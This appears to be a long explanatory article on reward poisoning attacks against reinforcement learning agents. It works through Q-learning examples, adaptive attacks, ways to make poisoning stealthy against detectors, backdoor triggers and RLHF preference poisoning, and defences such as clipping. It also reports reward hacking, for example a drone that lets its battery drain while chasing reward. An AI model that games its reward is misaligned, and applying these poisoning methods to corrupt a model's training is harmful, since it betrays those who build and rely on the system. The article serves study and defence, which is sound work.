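# Reward poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning: how false rewards and values mislead a learner, and when they can be detected

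## How a learner comes to depend on its rewards, and what an attacker can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The agent is never shown the correct action, so it tries different ones and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more reward. In reward poisoning, someone deliberately falsifies the rewards to make the agent learn something else. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who observes the agent interacting with its surroundings and modifies the rewards so that the agent adopts behaviour the adversary has chosen.

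Attackers can tamper with rewards because these often come from people or machines that the designer does not control. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of recommendation systems, which commonly treat clicks, purchases and viewing time as rewards, and conversational programs that use the user's mood. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot compliments a user, the user pretends to be angry, and the system records a negative reward for a harmless remark. The paper also cites Tay, the chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay is only a loose example because its users supplied remarks rather than false rewards, but its training signal also came from the public.

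### One update, worked twice

A state is the situation an agent is in, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Take a delivery robot that starts in a corridor and can go left or right. Going left ends the trip at a charging point, for a reward of 0.5. Going right gives no reward but leads to a junction, where the robot can go left to a store room, for a reward of 0.2, or right to the customer, for a reward of 1. The best policy is to go right both times, although the first step gives no reward. To find that policy, the agent needs to estimate the rewards an action leads to later as well as the immediate one. The Q-value is this estimate of the total reward the agent expects from taking a given action in a given state.

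Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action just taken, r the reward received and s′ the state the agent reaches. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and is the best return the agent currently expects from s′ onward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence shifts the old estimate. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker replaces r with r + δ. The rest of the rule stays the same, and the agent has no other source from which to recover the true r.

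Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. Suppose the table already holds the correct values for the two left turns (0.5 in the corridor, 0.2 at the junction), and holds 0.7 and 0.8 for the two right turns. The robot turns right at the junction and reaches the customer. The trip ends there, so there is no future term. With the true reward of 1, the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If an attacker subtracts 2 from the reward, the robot receives −1 and the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.1. This is below the 0.2 for turning left, so at the junction the robot now favours the store room.

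On the next trip the attacker does nothing. The robot goes right in the corridor, receives the true reward of 0 and arrives at the junction. Without the earlier attack, the best value at the junction would be 0.9, and the corridor estimate would rise to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.755. Because of the attack, the best value is 0.2, and the estimate falls to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.44. The robot now prefers the charging point, which has an estimate of 0.5. One false number has therefore reversed the robot's choice in two states, even though the reward before the second reversal was true.

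Q-learning is a temporal-difference learning method. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that these methods update value estimates from other learned estimates instead of waiting for the complete outcome. An error in one estimate therefore spreads to the estimates for earlier states, which are computed from it.

The poisoned robot also rarely collects the evidence that would correct it. Agents of this kind usually explore by picking a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 0.1, the robot turns right by chance one time in twenty in the corridor and one time in twenty at the junction, so it reaches the customer about once in 400 trips. A single true reward then raises the junction estimate only to 0.45. This corrects the robot's choice at the junction but not yet in the corridor, because 0.9 × 0.45 is still less than 0.5.

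Zhang and colleagues proved that if an attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the Q-values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of their true values. When γ is 0.9, this limit is ten times Δ, because the same shift enters at every step and the discounted shifts add up. An attacker who always adds the full Δ reaches the limit, so no tighter bound is possible. The amount of poisoning needed to force a chosen policy on a Q-learner depends on the gap between the values of the good and bad actions.

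### How attacks differ

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its current edition (NIST, 2025) classifies them by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The scheme applies to reinforcement learning with little change, though for reward poisoning the limit on the attacker's changes should be a separate category.

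A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts attacks into those on states, actions, rewards and the model itself, and finds that most of the literature concerns states, which are what the agent observes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adds attacks on the rules by which one state follows another. An attacker who targets the reward, or a value computed from it, can alter the reward as it arrives, the rewards in a stored dataset, the Q-values that agents send to one another, or the labels by which people mark one of a language model's answers as better than another. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that when several agents learn jointly through a server, poisoning can exploit the step that merges their contributions as well as the learning itself.

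Timing matters because it decides what the attacker can see before acting. Someone who tampers with a finished dataset has every reward in front of them at once, and Zhang and colleagues regard that as the easier problem. Someone who tampers during learning must choose each change on the spot, without knowing what the agent will do next. An adaptive attacker makes up for this by fitting each change to what the agent has learned so far; a non-adaptive one fixes in advance what to add for each state and action. (NIST uses "adaptive" differently, for attackers who know which defences are in place.)

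False rewards can mislead an agent even after its training is over. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies an agent with this weakness. The agent is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and it picks each action based on a record of its recent actions and rewards. An attacker who falsifies rewards in that record changes the agent's behaviour without altering the trained network.

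An attacker is usually called white-box if they know everything about the system, black-box if they know next to nothing, and gray-box if they fall in between. Zhang and colleagues consider a white-box attacker who knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and who sees the Q-table, state, action and true reward at each step. Only future random events are hidden from this attacker. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that studying white-box attacks tests systems against the worst case. If such an attack succeeds, it shows that the attack is possible, but not necessarily that it is likely. A proof that even this attacker must fail is also reassuring about all weaker attackers.

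An attacker may want the agent to learn specific behaviour, called a target policy. This policy need not cover every state; Zhang and colleagues allow an attacker to care about only a few. An attacker may instead want to cause general damage. In the work of Sasnauskas and colleagues, attackers try to lower the agent's true total reward and don't care how it fails. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, describes a simple version in which the attacker flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it whenever the agent's recent rewards are high, so the agent learns that its good actions are bad.

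Limits on the attacker take several forms that are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues cap the change to any single reward. Sasnauskas and colleagues let the attacker change only a certain share of the rewards and penalize it for moving their average too far. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues sum the absolute size of every change made during training and call this the total attack cost. Altering one reward by 10 and altering a hundred rewards by 0.1 are equal by this measure, although they would look very different to anyone inspecting the data.

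The same group showed that on some tasks, no attacker can succeed with only a little tampering. Their attacker falsifies rewards only when the agent strays from the target policy. On a vulnerable task, the agent strays less and less often, so the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, whereas on a robust task it grows in proportion to that number. Their proof covers linear tasks, in which rewards and transitions are weighted sums of a set of features. When actions share features, the attacker may be unable to make the alternatives look worse without also changing the reward of the target action.

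### Poisoning and reward hacking

An agent can also learn bad behaviour from rewards that no attacker has changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for radio coverage and hovers near users while its battery drains dangerously. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, and distinguishes agents that game an imperfect training signal from agents that break constraints the designers took for granted. In both cases, the rewards are exactly what the designer's formula prescribes, and the fault lies in the formula or the environment.

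Papers do not use these terms consistently. *TooBadRL* (2025), a paper on planting hidden triggers in agents, uses "reward hacking" for a step in which the attacker replaces the true reward with a large positive one whenever the agent takes the attacker's desired action while the trigger is present. By the distinction drawn here, that is poisoning. The distinction matters for detection because comparing each recorded reward with the designer's formula will expose a falsified reward but not hacking, where every reward matches the formula. Poisoning can also lead to hacking, when an attacker corrupts the data from which a reward function is learned and the agent then exploits the faulty function.

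### Alarms, misses and room to hide

The simplest detector is a threshold. *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* (Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues, 2020) begins with a sensor that counts cars on a stretch of road. Suppose that under normal conditions no reading differs from the previous one by more than some constant c, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever one does. This rule catches any forgery that jumps by more than c, but an attacker can make each reading c higher than the last and, after N readings, be c × N above the starting point without raising an alarm. If c is 10 cars, twenty readings are enough to add 200 nonexistent cars to the count.

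Now suppose the operator adds random noise to the readings to protect drivers' privacy. Honest readings then vary more, and the old limit would trigger constant alarms, so the operator loosens it to 1.1c, which honest readings stay within 99% of the time. The attacker can now invent 220 cars over twenty readings. Because about one honest reading in a hundred triggers an alarm, the attacker can also send a wildly false value about that often without making alarms more frequent than usual.

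A detector can raise a false alarm on honest data or miss an attack. Tightening its threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 honest rewards, and few operators would investigate them one by one. Detection is harder when the agent is still learning, because its honest rewards change as it improves, which makes older data a poor standard for judging new rewards.

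Giraldo and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the probability of an alarm during the attack exceeds the false alarm rate by no more than a small chosen margin, so whether an attack is stealthy depends on the test. To measure how well an attack could hide from any test on the same values, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A value's likelihood ratio is how many times likelier it is under the attacker's distribution than under the honest one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over values drawn from the attacker's distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and as it shrinks, even the best test makes more errors. Roughly, halving the divergence doubles the number of samples a detector needs for the same reliability.

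Noise in the rewards makes poisoning harder to detect. If honest rewards follow a bell curve and an attacker adds a constant to each, doubling the width of the curve cuts the divergence between honest and poisoned rewards to a quarter, so the detector needs four times as many samples. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) reports the same tendency for bell-shaped noise added for privacy. Its test is accurate when the noise is weak and becomes unreliable as privacy gets stronger.

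However, whether a small divergence makes an attack hard to detect depends on which data are compared. Suppose the delivery robot turns left and right equally often at the junction, and an attacker swaps the two rewards, giving 1 for the store room and 0.2 for the customer. Taken together, the rewards have the same values in the same proportions as before, so their KL divergence from honest data is zero, but the robot learns the wrong turn. A detector that kept separate records for left and right would detect the swap at the first delivery.

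### Three meanings of "optimal"

Papers on poisoning often describe an attack as optimal, and the word has at least three meanings. The optimal attack can be the one that achieves a given goal with the smallest total change, the one that does the most damage within a fixed limit on the changes, or the one that is hardest to detect while still doing a required amount of damage. The third definition needs the damage requirement because otherwise the optimal attack would be to do nothing.

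The smallest attack that gives the robot a lasting preference for the store room at the junction lowers the customer's reward from 1 to just under 0.2 and changes nothing else. The robot will then stop at the charging point and still collect 0.5, so this attack is not the most damaging. An attacker who wants it to end up with 0.2 must also falsify the reward for charging, which makes the total change larger. How hard either attack is to detect depends on the noise. If honest rewards from the customer typically vary by 0.1, a drop of 0.8 is obvious at once, and any change small enough to hide leaves the robot's policy intact. If they vary by 1, the same drop wouldn't stand out in a single reading, but it would show in the average over a few dozen deliveries.

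Papers differ in what they call an optimal attack. Zhang and colleagues minimise the number of rounds in which the agent's Q-values disagree with the target policy, given a cap on each change. They call this number the attack cost, although it measures time rather than the size of the changes. Sasnauskas and colleagues seek the most damage within a budget. Giraldo and colleagues look for the distribution of false values that shifts the average furthest while keeping its KL divergence from honest data below a limit, and they note that one could instead fix the damage and minimise the divergence. Their problem does not account for the sum of the changes, so an attack that is optimal in their sense may require large changes in total.

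## Changing a Q-learner's rewards while it learns

Zhang and colleagues test their ideas on a row of five squares, with the goal at the right end. The agent starts next to the goal and can step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent starts again. If the agent steps left in the left-most square, it hits a wall and stays where it is. With true rewards, the agent learns to go right everywhere. The attacker wants it to go right in every square except the left-most, where it should walk into the wall repeatedly.

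The last step gives a total reward of 0.9, since the agent also receives −0.1 for the move that brings it to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct Q-values for going right are 0.9, 0.71, 0.54 and 0.385, counting from the start towards the wall. In the left-most square, walking into the wall gives a reward of −0.1 and delays reaching the goal, so the correct Q-value for that action is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247. This is 0.139 lower than the Q-value for going right, the smallest difference between the two actions in the chain, and the attacker has to reverse it.

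### Two thresholds

Let Δ again be the largest change the attacker can make to any one reward. Since γ is 0.9, the attacker can in the long run raise the value of the wall by at most 10Δ and lower the value of going right by at most 10Δ. This closes a gap of at most 20Δ, so the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.0069. In the chain, the agent then still learns the policy it would have learned without the attack. On other tasks, an attacker who fails to impose the target policy may still leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have learned from true rewards.

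If Δ is above 0.132, an attack exists, which Zhang and colleagues prove by building one. They start with the correct Q-table, add Δ/(1 + γ) to the value of every target action, and subtract the same amount from the value of every other action. This is the table the attacker wants the agent to learn. They then work backwards from the Q-learning rule to find the rewards for which this table would be correct. Each such reward is the Q-value of an action minus the discounted best value of the next state. The Q-value changes by Δ/(1 + γ) and the discounted value by at most γ times that amount, so the reward changes by at most Δ, which is within the attacker's limit. The new table raises each target action by 2Δ/1.9 relative to the other actions, which is more than the difference of 0.139 once Δ passes 0.132.

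The second threshold is 19 times the first, and neither theorem establishes what happens between them. The lower threshold is based on an overestimate of what the attacker can do. Raising one action's value as far as possible requires adding Δ at every later step, while lowering the other's requires subtracting it. The attacker cannot do both, because both actions lead through the same squares. The upper threshold is for one particular attack, and a better attack may need less. In experiments with Δ at 0.1, every method that Zhang and colleagues tried kept the number of steps off target far below the 100,000 steps of each run.

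Zhang and colleagues recommend that designers choose rewards that leave a large gap between good and bad actions. Multiplying all the chain's rewards by ten would raise both thresholds tenfold. That helps against an attacker who can only change a reward by up to a fixed amount, but not against one who can replace it entirely.

### Why a fixed rule is slow

For their proof, Zhang and colleagues build a non-adaptive attack, meaning that its changes to the rewards are fixed. The attack eventually works, but it can take very long. The agent can learn to walk into the wall only when it is in the left-most square, and everywhere else it learns from the false rewards to go right, away from that square. After that, it reaches the left-most square only through a run of random steps.

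In the experiments the agent picks a random action 10% of the time, so it steps left by accident 5% of the time. At that rate, a recursion from Zhang and colleagues gives an expected wait of about 8,040 steps for a single visit to the left-most square. Adding a sixth square raises the wait to about 153,000 steps, and every further square multiplies it by roughly 19, so the wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

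A non-adaptive attacker can't solve the problem by rewarding the agent for walking left, because the bonus would remain after the agent had reached the wall and would conflict with the target policy in all the other squares. An adaptive attacker can reward steps to the left at first and remove the bonus later.

### The Fast Adaptive Attack

The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues uses this freedom. The attacker first ranks the target states, where they care what the agent does, by distance from the start, with the farthest first. In the chain, the left-most square comes first. For this square, the attacker devises a temporary policy of taking the shortest route there and then performing the target action.

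At every step, the attacker then makes the smallest reward change that teaches the temporary policy. If the agent takes the prescribed action, the attacker adds enough reward to raise that action's Q-value slightly above all others. If the agent takes another action, the attacker subtracts enough to push its Q-value slightly below that of the prescribed one. The attacker can calculate the exact amount because it sees the Q-table and knows the learning rate. Once the agent prefers the target action in the first square on the list, the attacker moves to the second, using a new temporary policy that preserves what the agent learned in the first. This repeats until the agent prefers the target action in every square on the list. After that, the attacker changes rewards only to keep the target policy in place.

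Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.9, as in the experiments. The agent's first step is to the right and reaches the goal, for a net reward of 0.9. Without interference, the Q-value of going right would rise to 0.81. Under the temporary policy the agent should go left, an action whose value is still zero, so the attacker subtracts slightly more than 0.9 from the reward and the value of going right ends just below zero. The agent then starts the next episode by going left.

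This one correction shows why the method needs a loose limit. Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that the method works as designed on the chain when Δ is 1, more than seven times the 0.132 that is enough for the slow attack. Under a tighter limit, the attacker must make smaller corrections and can no longer turn the agent around whenever it wants.

The order of the list also matters, because an attacker who first taught the agent to go right in the second square from the left would block the only route to the wall. The attacker can avoid this by working inwards from the far end.

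For k target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps during which the agent's Q-table disagrees with the target policy is at most

k · |S||A|H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) · (|A| / ε)^k · D

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, ε is the probability of a random action, and D is the longest expected trip between two states when the agent takes the best route. The first term allows for teaching the routes and the second for travelling to the target states. With two actions and ε at 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20. The bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if the attacker cares about very few of them, a number that grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. In the chain the attacker prescribes an action in every square, so the theorem promises nothing of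 the kind there. The attack did better than the theorem: on chains of 3 to 12 squares, the number of steps grew in proportion to the length.

On the five-square chain, over 1,000 runs, the non-adaptive attack from the proof left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 steps with Δ at 0.2. The Fast Adaptive Attack, which was designed by hand, needed 30.4 steps with Δ at 1. Zhang and colleagues then treated the attacker's task as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's state includes the agent's Q-table and its action is the change to the reward. They trained TD3, a standard deep learning algorithm, to improve on the Fast Adaptive Attack, and it reduced the number of steps to 13.

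The first two figures are not a fair comparison, because the adaptive attacker was allowed changes five times as large. Two other results suggest that most of the difference comes from adapting, not from the larger changes. The best non-adaptive attack TD3 found improved only slightly as Δ rose from 0.1 to 1, and with Δ at 2 its cost still grew exponentially with the length of the chain. But with Δ at 0.1 the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones, so watching the agent learn is of little use to an attacker who can make only small changes.

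TD3 also needed the handmade Fast Adaptive Attack as a starting point. Without it, TD3 never taught all the target actions in any of four experiments, because it rarely encountered the remote states. When it started from that attack, TD3 cut the time on one task in a 10 × 10 grid from about 1,000 steps to about 500. Teaching the farthest target state first was a poor order for that task, because that state lay in the middle of the route the attacker wanted the agent to follow.

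"Best" here means fastest, and the fastest attack is not the hardest to detect. The first correction in the example changes a reward of 0.9 to a number near zero. A monitor that checked only the overall range of rewards might miss this, because the new number lies between the two honest values, −0.1 and 0.9. But the true reward for reaching the goal is always the same, so a separate record for each square and action would expose the change immediately. The slow attack is harder to notice this way because it gives each action in each square a constant false reward, which would look consistent to someone who did not know the true rewards.

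### When false rewards must stay in range

Many systems accept rewards only within fixed limits, such as one to five stars. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an attacker can still succeed by changing only rewards when false rewards, like true ones, must lie between 0 and 1. Their attacker also never changes the reward for a target action. This second restriction limits the total change to rewards, because a successfully poisoned agent takes target actions almost all the time, and an attacker who had to falsify those rewards could never stop.

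Under these two restrictions, the attacker cannot make the agent learn some target policies. Rangi and colleagues prove this with a task of two states and two steps per episode. In the first state, staying gives a reward of 0.25 and leaving for the second state gives 1. In the second state, staying gives 0.6 and returning gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to stay wherever it is. An agent that starts in the first state and stays for both steps gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it leaves and then stays in the second state, the attacker can cut the reward for leaving to 0 but cannot reduce the 0.6 that follows, because staying is a target action. Leaving therefore yields at least 0.6 in total, so the agent will learn to leave.

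If the attacker could send a reward of −0.2 for leaving, the total would be 0.4 and the attack would succeed. It would also succeed within the range if the attacker raised the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to 1, but the attacker would have to add 0.75 at every such step for as long as training lasts. So the theorem rules out success with a small total change to the rewards, but leaves open whether an attacker who can keep changing them indefinitely could succeed.

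When rewards have no limits, Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker can impose any target policy by changing rewards by a total amount that grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes therefore requires only about ten times as much change. The result covers every learner whose regret also grows with √T. Regret is the reward a learner forgoes during training by not following the best policy from the start. The changed rewards make the target policy look best to the learner, so an efficient learner strays from it only about √T times, and the attacker changes rewards only when it strays.

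This attacker doesn't need to know the task in advance. They estimate average rewards by watching, but don't try to learn which states the actions lead to. To be safe, they punish each deviation from the target action as if it led to the highest possible future rewards and the target action led to the lowest. The excess punishment increases the total poisoning by a factor of only about √log T.

When rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker can get the same result by tampering with actions as well as rewards. If the agent chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent then learns to treat the action it chose as worthless. This attack requires much stronger access than changing rewards alone.

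An attack of this kind leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. Once the agent has settled down, it takes target actions nearly all the time, so someone who inspected only the later data would see almost nothing but true rewards. The evidence of the attack is in the early episodes and in the rare later steps when the agent takes another action.

### Which tasks resist cheap poisoning

Rangi and colleagues showed that resistant tasks exist, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found a way to recognize the linear ones. Given a task and a target policy, they solve an optimization problem to find the false rewards that make the target action beat every alternative by the widest possible margin in every state the target policy visits. The rewards for the target actions must stay unchanged, and the weights that produce the rewards may not exceed a fixed size. The attacker can succeed with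 a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T if and only if this widest margin is positive.

The half of the proof that covers a positive margin follows the reasoning about regret above. For the other half, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that if the margin is not positive, no small attack can control LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. "Robust" therefore means that small attacks fail against at least one ordinary learner, though they may still work on others.

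The test gives the same result for the two-state example. With false rewards confined to the range from 0 to 1, staying is worth 0.5 and leaving at least 0.6, so the widest margin is −0.1 and the task is robust. This holds only if some episodes begin in the second state. If they all began in the first, the target policy would never visit the second, and the attacker could remove the 0.6 with little tampering. Rangi and colleagues ruled this out by forbidding any change to the reward for a target action, even in states that the agent has no reason to visit.

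Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also recover the upper threshold that Zhang and colleagues found in 2020. If every state and action has its own independent reward and the attacker may change each by at most Δ, they obtain a margin of 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the upper threshold, 0.132 in the chain. This margin is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ₃. But it describes only the attack that Zhang and colleagues built, and their experiments succeeded with Δ at 0.1, so Δ₃ is not the exact limit of what is possible.

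The results seem to conflict mainly because the papers count different things. Zhang and colleagues count the steps during which the agent is off target, and let the attacker alter the rewards for target actions. When Δ is 0.2, their non-adaptive attack adds about 0.105 to the reward at the goal in every episode. They call the attack feasible because the number of steps off target is finite. But the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to T, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call failure.

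They also differ on which states matter. An agent that follows the target policy in the chain goes straight from the start to the goal and reaches the left-most square only by accident. By the 2026 criterion, which ignores unvisited states, the attacker has succeeded before changing anything. The waits in the chain are enormous because the attacker is required to control what the agent does in a square it hardly ever visits. Because those visits are so rare, walking into the wall there barely reduces the agent's reward. The chain is therefore good evidence of how quickly an attacker can take control, but weak evidence of how much damage an attack does.

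Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on four simulated tasks, including one where the attacker wants a two-legged robot to run backwards. Most tasks like these are not linear, so the researchers trained a program to describe each in approximately linear form. For each task, they collected 100 descriptions that the test labelled attackable and 100 labelled robust. In runs of up to 20,000 episodes, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in 97% to 100% of the attackable cases. The attack failed in 88% to 93% of the robust cases.

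These predictions are good but limited. The same task could produce an attackable description in one training run and a robust one in the next, so the verdict applies to the description rather than to the robot. The verdict is also unreliable when the margin is near zero. On artificial tasks with margins between −0.1 and 0.1, adding strong noise to the estimated rewards left the verdict correct only 60% of the time, while verdicts in clear cases were still correct at least 98% of the time.

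### Agents that use neural networks

A Q-table is impractical when an agent must handle camera images or the angles of a robot's joints, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate values or choose actions. Sun and colleagues published an early attack on the rewards of such agents in 2020, but the attacker had to know the learning rule and see a whole batch of training data before altering any of it. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) removed both requirements. Its attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but doesn't know the algorithm or how the environment works, and can't spare the computing power to learn about them. The attacker tries to make the best policy that the agent finds during training as poor as possible.

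In the attacks Xu and colleagues propose, the attacker picks an arbitrary action for every state before training begins. In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker punishes the agent whenever it takes that action, so the agent learns to avoid it, even in states where it was the right choice. This ruins the policy in a maze where a single correct turn leads to the exit, but in an open space with many routes, the agent can walk around the forbidden moves. For such tasks, the paper proposes "action inducing", in which the attacker punishes every action except the arbitrary one, so the agent learns an arbitrary policy.

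Both attacks are non-adaptive, and they require little total change to the rewards because the agent, like simpler learners, soon stops taking the actions the attacker punishes. A cruder attack that altered rewards at random times had little effect in most tests, since it made good and bad actions look worse by the same amount.

Xu and colleagues tested six algorithms on eight standard control tasks, with the attacker altering between 0.5% and 20% of the rewards. In most cases at least one of the two attacks greatly reduced performance, but the better attack varied with the task and the algorithm. Some attacks failed, for example against a variant of deep Q-learning on a simulated moon landing. Xu and colleagues suspect that this agent did not learn efficiently enough for their reasoning to apply, which would mean a poor learner can be harder to mislead than a good one.

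Xu and colleagues limited the attacker's budget to keep the attack stealthy, but they did not test it against a detector. The attack altered only 0.5% of the rewards, though each change was large. They made each one larger than the average difference per step between the best and the worst policy, because smaller changes might not have influenced the agent. As before, how visible such changes are depends on the noise in honest rewards.

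Unlike the 2022 attacks, a method that Xu and Singh published in 2025 can steer an agent towards behaviour the attacker chooses. It limits both the total change and the largest single change. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used it as a baseline in their experiments. Their results also suggest that deep learning agents are not always vulnerable, because for some combinations of task description and target policy the attacker had to keep tampering at full strength and still failed.

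### Defences and what they assume

One defence is to use a learner that tolerates some false data. Rangi and colleagues discuss an algorithm called BARBAR-RL, whose regret grows with √T + C², where C is the total amount of tampering. If C grows more slowly than √T, the agent still learns a nearly optimal policy, so an attacker needs tampering on the order of at least √T to defeat the algorithm. The attacks above use about that much, so the guarantee does not cover them.

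Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) assume an adaptive attacker. According to *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, they model defence as a bandit game, in which the defender repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. They give algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so over time the defender does almost as well per round as with the best single option in hindsight. This is valuable against an opponent whose strategy is unknown, but if every option is weak against the attacker, the defender will only learn to choose the least weak one.

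*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* itself proposes a much simpler filter for the wireless network described earlier, where the attacker inverts or shrinks rewards when the agent is doing well. The filter collects the first ten rewards and computes their average and standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. It then clips each later reward to between −2 and 2 and discards it if it is more than one or two standard deviations from the average of recently accepted rewards. In simulations of the inversion attack, the agent reached a higher and steadier transmission rate with the filter than without it.

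The filter relies on the attacker doing nothing during the first ten steps, and on false rewards standing out afterwards. Inverted rewards often stand out, because a large positive reward becomes a large negative one. Shrunken rewards may not, since a reward multiplied by 0.9 will usually stay within the accepted band. The study includes a shrinking attack, which with one setting harmed the agent more than inversion did, but the published test of the filter covers only inversion. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could also keep every false reward just inside the band and slowly shift the average, as in the traffic-counting example.

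The filter also discards honest rewards. If these follow a bell curve, a limit of one standard deviation discards about 32% of them, and a limit of two discards about 5%. The filter recomputes the spread from accepted rewards alone, which tends to narrow the band further. An agent that suddenly discovers a much better policy will earn rewards far above its old average, which the filter would treat as an attack.

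Clipping also limits attacks that go undetected, because it forces every reward into a fixed range. Rangi and colleagues proved that, under this condition, an attacker cannot impose some target policies without a large amount of tampering. Clipping also rules out the huge punishments used in the unlimited attacks, even if the attacker knows about the defence. The protection depends on the range and the task. In the five-square chain, clipping rewards to between −2 and 2 would not have stopped the first correction of the Fast Adaptive Attack, which only needs to turn 0.9 into slightly less than zero.

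## Rewriting the rewards in a stored dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of past experience without acting itself. For example, it might learn from records of how doctors treated their patients, because letting it experiment on patients would be dangerous. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A simple offline learner first builds a model of the task by averaging the rewards for each action in each state and counting how often each next state followed. It then computes the policy that would be best if the model were correct.

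The learner cannot collect new data, which helps an attacker who edits the dataset before training. But unlike an online attacker, this attacker cannot steer the agent away from good actions while the data is being collected. Any examples of good behaviour stay in the dataset even if their rewards are changed.

### The smallest change that works

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat the attack as an optimization problem. Their attacker knows the file and the learner's method, and may change any reward by any amount but nothing else. Let r⁰ be the list of honest rewards, r the list of false ones and π†(s) the target action in state s. The attacker looks for the r that minimizes

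‖r − r⁰‖

subject to the condition that, in every state s and for every other action a,

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

where Q holds the values that the learner will compute from the false rewards. The margin ε is a small positive number chosen by the attacker. Without it there would be no cheapest attack, because the attacker could always save a little by moving closer to a tie. "Optimal" here means cheapest, and the bars stand for whichever measure of total change the attacker prefers: the sum of the changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, or the largest single change.

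All the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can find the attack that changes the rewards least. An attack always exists if the file contains every action in every state at least once. In the proof, each target action gets a reward ε higher than that of any other action. Since ε can be tiny, such rewards fit into any permitted range, so limits on reward size cannot rule out the attack. Even tasks that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found robust online can be poisoned in a file, because the attacker has to change the rewards of target actions only once.

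The size of the smallest successful attack depends on how far the target policy is from being the best. Let G be the largest amount by which any target action falls short of the lead it needs. If the attacker measures an attack by its largest single change, the smallest successful attack has a size between (1 − γ)G/2 and (1 + γ)G/2. Apart from the margin, these bounds match the two thresholds in the five-square chain. If the attacker measures the sum of the changes, the size also grows with the number of records. The learner averages the rewards for each action, so duplicating every record doubles the total change required.

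Ma and colleagues also prove that an attacker can keep the overall change to the rewards as small as possible by adding the same amount to every reward for a given action in a given state. Those rewards vary around their average exactly as the original ones did, so a detector that looked only for unusual variation would miss the attack.

### What the attacks changed

The smallest experiment has two states. In each, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The file has one record for each of the four combinations of state and action. The attacker wants the agent to prefer moving by a margin of 1. The smallest attack by the square-root measure swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, which gives the attack a size of 2. With γ at 0.9, the agent learns a value of 10 for moving and 9 for staying.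 As with the delivery robot's swapped rewards, the overall mix of values stays the same.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied reward shaping, which changes rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. In this task it lowered all four rewards by 1. That change also has a size of 2, but the agent still learned to stay, so the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does.

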